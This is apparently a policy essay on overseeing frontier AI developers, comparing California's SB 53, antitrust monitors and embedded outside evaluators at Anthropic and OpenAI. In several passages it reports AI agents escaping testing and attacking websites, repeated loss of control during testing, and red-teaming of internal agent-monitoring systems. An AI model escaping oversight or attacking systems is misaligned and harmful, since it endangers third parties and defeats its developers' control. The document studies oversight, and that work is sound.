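SB 53 had a different problem, its narrow scope. California officials said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The statute's definition of a critical safety incident suggests why. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher. An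 attack in which hundreds of AI agents spend days breaking into another company can fall outside this definition.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blamed Governor Newsom's preference for a narrow law. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. After the attack, OpenAI also wanted a wider law, and in August it called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

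On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general instead sued OpenAI in state court under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. By its own account, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. It also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

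The complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) gives the example of the continuous monitoring that the Preparedness Framework calls for. No court has ruled on these allegations. If the state wins, OpenAI's published framework will have helped hold the company to account for something that the AI safety law did not require it to report. The attorney general also wants an injunction, which would put OpenAI under a behavioural remedy much like Apple's.

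### Missing reports and changing limits

A safety report is less useful if it appears after the model does. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report and published the first version about three weeks later. Google said the early release had been experimental. In February 2025, xAI published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months, but the final version is dated 20 August.

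No statute set a deadline for either company. SB 53 now sets one for transparency reports, and it makes no exception for an "experimental" model that the public can use. But the law cannot ensure that a report contains what the developer's framework led people to expect.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet SB 53's requirements. It committed the company to assigning each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories, including loss of control. Forlini reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project counts these as at least three violations.

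OpenAI says it is confident it complied. It published assessments of the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. It describes the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the legal requirements. The Midas Project answers that the older framework contains no assessment of loss of control.

OpenAI has to explain either why its transparency reports did not summarise the tiers it assigned and kept private, or how it complied with the newer framework without assigning any. It might argue that its other tests assessed the same risks, but that would be hard to defend for loss of control if the Midas Project is right. Two overlapping frameworks make such disputes more likely because a company can cite whichever one it followed. A law could prevent this by requiring each developer to name a single binding document.

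Anthropic provides the clearest case of a company changing a safety requirement shortly before it applied. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with special access to the systems that run a model. It recorded the change in its policy's public version history. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. A company might make such a change because it learned that the old requirement was impractical, or because it wanted to release a model that it could not yet protect as promised.

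Time reported a larger change in February 2026. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. It argued, among other things, that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors carried on. OpenAI had already allowed for the same worry in its Preparedness Framework, which since April 2025 has let the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

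The argument about competitors is serious, because a developer that stops while less careful companies continue may lose influence over how the technology develops without making anyone safer. But a developer that accepts this argument is likely to abandon its own limits when competition is most intense, which is also when it has the most to gain from ignoring them. This strengthens the case for a common legal minimum, which would bind competitors too.

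### The case for self-written frameworks

The science is too young for regulators to have written better frameworks themselves. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy in February 2026, and a legislature that wrote one into law in 2025 would probably have chosen badly. Correcting the mistake would then have required a new law, whereas a developer can correct its framework in a week.

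Developers also know their own systems best. They see how a model behaves during training, and they know which safeguards have failed before and what a test would cost. California's legislature relied partly on this argument when it wrote in SB 53's findings that policymakers could "leverage industry expertise". Differing frameworks also let outsiders compare approaches before a government makes one compulsory.

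Publishing a safety framework helps even when the framework is weak. The Midas Project based both of its complaints against OpenAI on documents OpenAI had published. If the law had required only "reasonable care", the group might have had no specific promise to hold the company to. New York's governor objected to the original RAISE Act on similar grounds, because a developer could not have known in advance which risks a court would call unreasonable.

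These are good reasons to let developers write the first draft, but weaker reasons to let them also approve it, decide when its limits apply and change those limits at will, because developers know the system but have a stake in these decisions. A regulator can rely on a developer's expertise and still reject a framework that leaves out an obvious danger.

New York's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026) would create part of that power. It would have the state's new AI office set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, after consulting developers, academics and others, and review them every year. The bill was still in committee in June 2026. Its aim of preventing "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk" is as broad as the language the governor rejected, but the office would turn that aim into specific regulations before anyone had to comply.

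A simpler legal change would let a developer strengthen its framework immediately but require it to announce any weakening 90 days in advance and to apply the old limit to any model it had already started training. The template for frameworks under the EU Code from METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, already includes a changelog and a list of events that should prompt a review. A waiting period would sometimes make a developer keep running a test it knew to be useless, but a few months of that seems a small drawback compared with letting a company relax a limit just as its next model reaches it.

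## Monitors appointed under antitrust orders

A better-worded duty achieves little if nobody checks whether the developer obeys it, and SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check. Antitrust authorities also need to check compliance, and they sometimes appoint a monitor to watch a company carry out a remedy. In Europe this is usually a monitoring trustee. In American cases about complicated technology, the court may instead set up a technical committee of several experts.

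### What a monitor does

Suppose the authority in the earlier example has ordered the owner of the cold store to store rivals' fish during the same hours and at the same temperature as its own.

The company often proposes candidates for monitor, and the authority approves one. The owner of a refrigerated warehouse, for example, could propose three people who have never worked in one. An authority can also rely on an employee of the company, who already knows its systems but depends on it for a salary and promotion. In September 2026, the judge in a separate case about Google's advertising technology ordered Google to appoint an internal compliance monitor, according to The News International's *US Judge rejects Google Ad tech breakup, orders open auctions* (2026).

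The company usually pays the monitor, which seems fair if it broke the law. But a monitor who hopes for more such work has a reason not to annoy companies, and the company can delay the monitoring by disputing the bills.

The monitor then needs access. At the cold store, this means reading the temperature logs, talking to staff and visiting unannounced at three in the morning. The company may hand over summaries instead of the logs, or take weeks to answer questions. In March 2024, France's competition authority fined Google €250 million for breaking commitments it made in a dispute with news publishers. *Designing the Technical Committee* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Google's breaches included failing to cooperate with the monitoring trustee.

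The monitor then reports to the authority. If it reports every six months, the authority may learn of a broken freezer after the fishing season has ended. A report can also be accurate but miss the problem, for example by confirming the freezer's temperature while rivals' fish spoils in a queue outside.

The authority may need to replace a monitor who resigns, does poor work or turns out to have a conflict of interest. If the company must first propose new names and negotiate a new contract, it could go unsupervised for months.

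### Microsoft in Europe

In March 2004, the European Commission decided that Microsoft had abused its dominant position in two ways. It had tied its media player to Windows, which put other media players at a disadvantage. It had also withheld information from rival makers of server software, which runs the computers that store an office's files and manage its printers and user accounts. The Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and imposed a remedy for each abuse.

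Microsoft obeyed the untying order by selling a version of Windows without the media player, but it cost as much as the full version and hardly anyone bought it. A monitoring trustee could not have made this remedy work, because the trustee would have found that version on sale and truthfully reported that Microsoft had complied.

The other remedy was much harder to check. A rival's server works properly with Windows PCs only if it follows the same rules for exchanging messages. Microsoft had to describe these rules, called protocols, completely and accurately, and offer the documents to rivals on reasonable terms. One missing detail could make many pages useless, and an official who had never written software would probably not notice that it was missing.

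In October 2005, the Commission appointed Neil Barrett, a British computer scientist, as monitoring trustee from a shortlist that Microsoft had supplied. Barrett found that programmers could not build working software from the documents. Microsoft revised them repeatedly, but the Commission did not accept that Microsoft was complying until October 2007, more than three and a half years after the decision.

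A month earlier, the EU's General Court had upheld most of the decision but annulled the part about the trustee. The Commission had wanted the trustee to be able to demand access to Microsoft's documents, premises, employees and source code without going through the Commission. The court ruled that the Commission could not delegate its investigative powers in this way and had no legal basis for making Microsoft pay for the trustee. The ruling on powers is understandable, because a private expert does not answer to the public as an official does. But the judgment meant that the Commission had to pay for any outside expert and make any compulsory demands for information itself.

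The Commission has not appointed a trustee in a prohibition case since, according to Wolters Kluwer. In commitments cases, it has used trustees for about half of the purely behavioural remedies, most of the mixed ones and all of the structural ones, or roughly 30 of the 51 commitments decisions in the EU study.

The difference arises because a company that offers commitments can agree to a trustee as part of the deal. The Commission therefore lacks trustees in the cases where the company has fought hardest and is perhaps most likely to look for gaps. Few cases are affected, though, because most prohibition decisions contain no remedy for a trustee to monitor.

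### Microsoft's technical committee in the United States

The November 2002 judgment in American enforcers' separate case against Microsoft contained a similar duty to document protocols. It also created a three-member technical committee, which the court appointed on the plaintiffs' recommendation. Unlike the European trustee, the committee had secure legal powers to interview employees, read source code and hire its own staff.

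By 2006, the committee and its staff totaled 40 people, with offices in California and near Microsoft's in Washington state. They installed software in Microsoft's facilities to record the messages its products exchanged, and compared the messages with the documents. They also tested Windows Vista and Internet Explorer 7 before release, when Microsoft could still fix problems fairly cheaply.

Microsoft had expected to finish the documents in nine months. But it had never properly recorded how its protocols worked, and some of the engineers who knew had left. It later admitted to the judge that it had drastically underestimated the "complexity, cost, and duration" of one project to check the documents. The committee's engineers had to work out parts of the system from its behaviour and wrote some of the documentation themselves. Microsoft's documentation staff grew from 10 people to 800 by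 late 2008.

The judgment required compliance but gave no timetable for correcting errors, so the committee gave Microsoft seven days to deal with a high-priority problem and 17 days for a medium-priority one. Response times fell, and Microsoft resolved hundreds of outstanding problems, but the work still went on for years. The judgment was due to expire in 2007, but the court repeatedly extended parts of it, and it ended in May 2011.

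Arnao and colleagues consider the committee instrumental to the remedy's success. Their contributors include employees of DuckDuckGo and adMarketplace, which would benefit from a powerful committee overseeing Google. They acknowledge that Microsoft hired so many people partly because of the European case. But the committee's role in finding and correcting errors seems clear.

Most of this evidence concerns implementation. It shows that the documents improved, but not that they helped rival server makers win customers. Although the committee had strong powers, it could not demand records that Microsoft had never kept, so the work was slow.

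### The Google search committee

When Judge Amit Mehta refused to break up Google in September 2025, he ordered a technical committee to help the plaintiffs enforce the data-sharing and other remedies. The committee has five members and several tasks:

- It recommends the security standards that a competitor must meet before receiving Google's data, and it audits those competitors.
- It advises on how to protect users' privacy and how often Google must share the data.
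- It helps draft standard licences under which competitors can show Google's search results and advertisements.
- It investigates complaints and can demand documents from Google.

The committee's remit includes some of the hardest decisions in the case, such as how much detail to remove from search records. Removing more protects users but makes the records less useful to competitors. MacCarthy (2025), in *The Limits of Antitrust Remedies in the Google Search Case*, objects that the judge left this trade-off to the committee when he could have set clearer requirements himself, such as that the data remain usable for building a rival search engine.

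Hammer notes in *Behavioral Antitrust Realism* that the judge also rejected the plaintiffs' broad anti-circumvention and anti-retaliation provisions. The committee may therefore find a tactic that defeats the order's purpose without clearly violating its wording. Google can object to the committee's recommendations in court.

The committee took months to set up. The judgment became final on 5 December 2025, and the court appointed the first three members, whom the parties had nominated, on 21 January 2026. In February, the plaintiffs wanted full-time members on salaries like those of senior Silicon Valley executives, and Google, which must cover the cost, disagreed, according to PYMNTS. The members could not start until they had signed agreements on services, confidentiality and indemnity, which took until 30 March. They then chose the other two members, a Yale professor and a technology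 executive, and the judge approved both.

The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) gives a mixed account of Google's cooperation. Google supplied documents about its existing licences within four days of a request and paid the committee's first bills within three weeks. But the committee asked on 2 April to interview a Google employee about security standards, and a month later Google had not named anyone. The plaintiffs rejected Google's first choice of compliance officer, the employee responsible for its compliance with the judgment, and approved its second in late March. This is the plaintiffs' account, which Google could dispute before the same judge.

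Competitors were likely to start receiving data in late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest. The order lasts six years, and the judge had allowed about a year for setup. In late October 2026 the sides were still arguing about the order's scope, and Google told the court that the plaintiffs' proposals went beyond what the judge had ordered (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). Both sides have appealed and asked the appeals court to hear the appeals as soon as 9 December. There is no evidence yet on whether the committee will help competition.

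The committee will also depend on competitors to tell it when the data arrives late or incomplete. Google and the plaintiffs have fought over how much of this confidential information Google may see. Google can fairly claim to know the evidence against it, but a small search company may keep quiet if it fears Google will learn who complained. In June, the judge said Google deserved more information about the committee, according to May (2026) in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*.

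The EU is also arranging a transfer of Google's search data, under the Digital Markets Act, but with less outside checking of Google. From January 2027, search companies that license the data must pass external audits. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, reports DuckDuckGo's complaint that nobody outside Google will check Google's figures on its costs and its filtering of the data. If Google overstated its costs or filtered out too much, competitors could pay more or get worse data. DuckDuckGo has an interest here as a competitor of Google, but it is still odd to audit only the companies the remedy is meant to help.

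### What the EU study recommends

The EU study recommends appointing a monitoring trustee in every antitrust remedy decision unless there are compelling reasons not to. Arenas lists six ways in which the Commission could have more control over the trustee. It could:

- ask the company to propose more than one candidate
- make the final choice
- replace a trustee quickly if problems arise, including a suspected conflict of interest
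- set limits on the trustee's powers
- allow the appointment of technical experts
- set up a suitable management structure for complex cases that need a lot of monitoring.

The researchers also want to change the law so that the Commission can charge the company for monitoring in prohibition cases. That would remove one of the two obstacles the General Court identified. The proposal, as Arenas presents it, does not address the other, so a trustee whom the company refused to let in might still have to ask the Commission to demand the documents.

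Other recommendations would make a trustee's job easier. Every decision, even a simple order to stop, would require the company to report on its compliance. In difficult cases, the Commission would hire an independent adviser while designing the remedy. An adviser in the Microsoft case might have asked in 2004 why anyone would buy the version of Windows without the player. The Commission would also have a permanent remedies unit, whose staff could apply lessons from one case to the next.

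The proposals are sensible, but the case studies don't prove that trustees make remedies work. Thomas Hoehn, who co-wrote the study, works as a monitoring trustee and could benefit if the Commission appointed more of them. He had been involved in the Microsoft and Mastercard cases and took no part in evaluating them.

### Objections to monitors

Monitors are expensive. Forty people to watch one company would be excessive for most remedies, and a simple ban on a contract clause hardly needs any. The cost matters little to Google, and recruiting monitors is probably harder than paying them. Members and staff of the search committee may not work for Google or its competitors for a year after they leave, unless the court approves. The two sides' proposed list of competitors, in the US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026), includes Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An AI engineer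 who joined the committee would give up many of the best-paid jobs in the field for a year after leaving.

The restriction is meant to prevent capture, in which monitors come to favour the company they are supposed to watch. They may want a job there, or come to share the views of the people they deal with every day. But Barrett's work for the Commission shows that a monitor from the company's own shortlist can still be very critical. Google might fear the opposite bias, since the judge called the committee the government's "enforcement arm".

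Hammer warns that long-running remedies turn judges into "quasi-regulators". The judge in the Google case has voiced a similar concern about refereeing the details, and he has already dealt with disputes over the committee members' pay and access to information. The US Supreme Court has said that courts are poorly suited to act as "central planners". A committee can settle technical questions that would otherwise reach the judge, but its own rules and recommendations create new questions. MacCarthy would prefer Congress to create a regulator for the industry. That seems a good solution where many companies need supervision for years, but an authority supervising one company cannot wait for a new law.

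The most serious objection is that a monitor may confirm that a company has complied without seeing what effect compliance had. After the Commission's 2018 decision on Android, Google's operating system for phones, Google introduced a screen on which users could choose a search engine, and auctioned the places on it. The auction favoured the search engines that earned the most from each user who chose them, and these were often not the ones users preferred. A monitor who checked only that the screen appeared and that the auction followed its published rules would have reported no breach. Google changed the design after about two years, under threat of further proceedings.

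A monitor can avoid this mistake by measuring results as well as conduct. Arnao and colleagues suggest that the Google committee track market outcomes and compare how quickly Google answers similar searches for its own users and for competitors. A judge who saw such figures could decide to strengthen the order. That may be harder in Europe. Scott Morton and van den Boom (2025) argue in *Are competition authorities equipped to combat entrenched digital monopolies?* that EU law gives the Commission too little freedom to impose effective remedies. Scott Morton is a paid expert for advertisers suing Google, but the Windows case supports the point that good monitoring cannot make up for a weak order. Microsoft would still have been complying even if a trustee had told the Commission every month that almost nobody was buying the version without the player.

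## Outside auditors and evaluators at AI companies

Most of the outside evaluators who now work inside AI companies have nobody to appeal to if the company shuts them out, whereas a monitor appointed under an antitrust order can go back to the court or the European Commission. The companies invited these evaluators in, on terms the companies agreed to and could decline to renew. Some have still published serious criticism.

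### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that, at the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

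The companies committed to setting up an internal safety team, using outside auditors, adopting technical safety controls and having an independent board committee review their compliance. They gave no dates until 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company then agreed to do.

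| What the company will do | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own model safety team | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

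The dates make the accord easier to check, but a company can meet most of them with very little effort. It can meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, and Stan points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The order of the dates is also odd, because a company must hire the auditor a month before it must have any standards to audit, and the board committee may meet before the auditor has found anything. A company that aims to hold that meeting but fails to has arguably still complied.

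The wording may have weakened since September. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described the pledge as a commitment to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". The December list mentions only an "external auditor", with no stated requirement that the auditor be independent.

An auditor usually checks a company's claims against an agreed standard, while an evaluator tries to find out how a model behaves, whatever the company has claimed. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature, because AI companies don't make standardised safety claims and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. If Cotra is right, an auditor could for now check whether a company followed its own procedures, but not whether those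 procedures made anyone safer.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". A company that missed a deadline would therefore risk bad publicity and White House disapproval, but would face no penalty under the accord.

### METR at Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model may also cause harm while only the developer's staff are using it. The risk depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and evaluators cannot assess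 those procedures by testing the model alone.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and called on other developers to do the same. The following month, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

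According to a Ukrainian report on the agreement by Dmytro Syzov (2026), METR's six-person team has company laptops, space in Anthropic's offices and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may then describe the redactions in general terms and say whether it considers them justified.

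Anthropic compares this arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing examiners in the largest banks. But a bank examiner works for a government agency, and the bank cannot remove the examiner. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

Gyges also considers METR too close to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. But the field is small, and excluding everyone with friends at an AI company might exclude most of the people who know how to do the work.

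### What METR found and what Anthropic redacted

These ties have not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff and had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results.

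METR next reviewed the report Anthropic published in August. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about fifteen staff interviews and studied internal data on computing power, test scores and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

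In the public version of its report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

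Anthropic's public sentence was defensible if read literally, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was more reassuring than the private report. Nobody outside the company could have noticed the difference without seeing both.

The speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but called it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. The review may have influenced that decision, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

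METR also published its own estimate of the speed-up on 5 November. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

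These redactions leave outsiders with little to check. Brinsa reports that METR's published analysis of test scores gives a speed-up of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the assumptions. That range runs from hardly any change to Anthropic making almost three years of its former progress in one. METR settled near the middle partly because of evidence that readers cannot see, so they have to trust METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

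Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. The explanation is reasonable, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help the companies that worry safety researchers. But the same information is commercially valuable to Anthropic, and a reader cannot tell whether a particular cut was made for safety or commercial reasons.

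METR notes that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" from this work, which is much broader than the categories announced in October. METR began the work in August, so the older terms may have carried over. A future assessment should show whether the narrower terms make a difference.

A company may also leave its rights unused. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed the review entirely but made no redactions. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report, so it probably contained less that Anthropic wanted to protect.

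### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed Amodei and promised outside researchers "employee level" access. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The programme appears much more restrictive than Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce also describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

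METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and Transluce will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks much like contract work, and in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it can't do much to reassure the public if mainly OpenAI sees the results.

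The table compares METR's October terms at Anthropic with those of the two best-documented OpenAI agreements. The details for Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and statements that Mowshowitz quotes.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
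| Access | Like an employee's | Selected models, training data and records | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| What the company may redact | Information in narrow, preset categories | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Another limit on publishing | None announced | OpenAI must confirm what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
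| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | Whether a redaction was justified | How redactions and refusals affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay can be sensible when a report describes a weakness that attackers could exploit, but a company could use the delay to keep a bad finding out of the news until after a launch.

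The rule about employees guards against mistaken claims and casual remarks, which are poor evidence, but it also gives OpenAI control over the information that is hardest to get in any other way. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a safety monitor for a weekend, and no record of it survives. If OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo cannot publish it, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

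Transluce cannot publish what it learns about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. It will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can press the company to act, but outsiders won't see the full findings.

OpenAI says the agreements fulfill the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. OpenAI has therefore probably already met the December deadline for hiring an auditor, although Transluce's six weeks will not end until January.

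Limited access can still be useful. In the summer of 2026, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored the AI agents its staff use. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

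### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Both companies decide who may inspect them. The best evidence on why that matters comes from an experiment at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

In Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to have an outside firm measure their emissions every year and report the results to the state's regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor that reported high emissions could expect to lose the customer.

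The economists worked with the regulator on 473 factories in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half of them, chosen at random, under the old system and put the rest under a new one for two years. The new system made several changes:

- A random draw decided which auditor went to which factory.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly.
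- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of the audited factories and repeated the measurements, a procedure known as a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (the soot and dust in smoke), when 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that they invented numbers that would pass. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading above the limit as legal.

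Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The factories' emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This was a modest change relative to the differences between factories, and the worst polluters accounted for most of it. Better checking therefore improved the outcome as well as the reports, which the evidence on most antitrust monitors does not show. But the economists introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

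### How far the Gujarat result applies to AI

A back-check works because two engineers who put a probe in the same chimney should get similar readings. AI evaluators have nothing so simple to measure. If one team finds that a model deceives its users and another does not, the first may have found a real problem or written a misleading test. A back-check would probably be most useful for checks that are easier to repeat, such as whether a developer ran the tests it described or whether its monitoring covered every model.

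The Gujarat auditors also reported to a regulator that could punish factories, whereas the accord gives no public body the power to act on an AI company auditor's findings. An accurate report might embarrass a company into changing, as METR's work on monitoring perhaps did at OpenAI, but the Gujarat experiment did not test what auditors achieve when embarrassment is the only sanction.

Random assignment is harder with so few evaluators. If only four organisations can do the work and one of them has just helped a developer design its safeguards, only three are eligible to evaluate that developer. Developers also have much more reason than factory owners in Gujarat did to care which evaluator they are assigned, because an evaluator with employee-like access could steal secrets worth billions of dollars.

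Some nonprofit evaluators take no payment for their work with AI companies, so in that work they don't face the simplest temptation the Gujarat auditors faced, which was to please a paying client. According to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although AI companies have provided access and free use of their models. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot.

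They still depend on the companies for access, however. An organisation that exists to study frontier models can do little without it, so it may soften its criticism to keep that access, as an auditor might to keep a fee. METR's published criticism suggests that it has resisted this pressure so far. But the accord creates demand for auditors at six companies at once, and some of the firms that do this work will probably charge for it and hope to sell the same companies other services. Their conflict of interest would then be much closer to that of the auditors in Gujarat.

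### Protection for employees who report problems

An evaluator can ask for a record only if it suspects the record exists, but an employee may already know that a team skipped a test or that a manager changed the test's results. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report such misconduct.

SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from punishing a covered employee for reporting a concern if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The developer also may not use a contract to prevent such a report. The employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

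Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns internally and anonymously. They must update the person monthly on the investigation, and normally inform the company's officers and directors at least quarterly. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports received.

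These rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may not protect a contractor, or an engineer who trains models and sees a colleague delete a worrying result. California's general whistleblower law protects a wider group of employees who report violations of the law, but an AI company can do something dangerous without violating any law. In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive protects contractors as well as employees, and the AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

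Outside evaluators are not on SB 53's list of people employees can report to, so an employee who reveals confidential information to METR or Apollo depends mostly on the company's permission. Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to METR, which solves the problem as long as Anthropic continues to do so.

Whistleblowers also have limits as a source. They may misunderstand what they saw, bear a grudge, or hold shares that would lose value if they spoke. Legal protection does not guarantee that anyone else in a small industry will hire them. They are most useful when an evaluator or regulator can follow up a vague tip ("look at what happened to the May test results") by asking for the files.

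### Redrafting "hire an external auditor"

A company could meet a deadline for hiring an external auditor by signing a contract on 30 December with a consulting firm owned by one of its former managers. The contract could ask the firm to check the company's safety policy for internal consistency, forbid it to publish anything and give it until 2029 to finish.

The following redraft illustrates how a law could close those gaps. It assumes a regulator runs the system, though the accord does not provide one.

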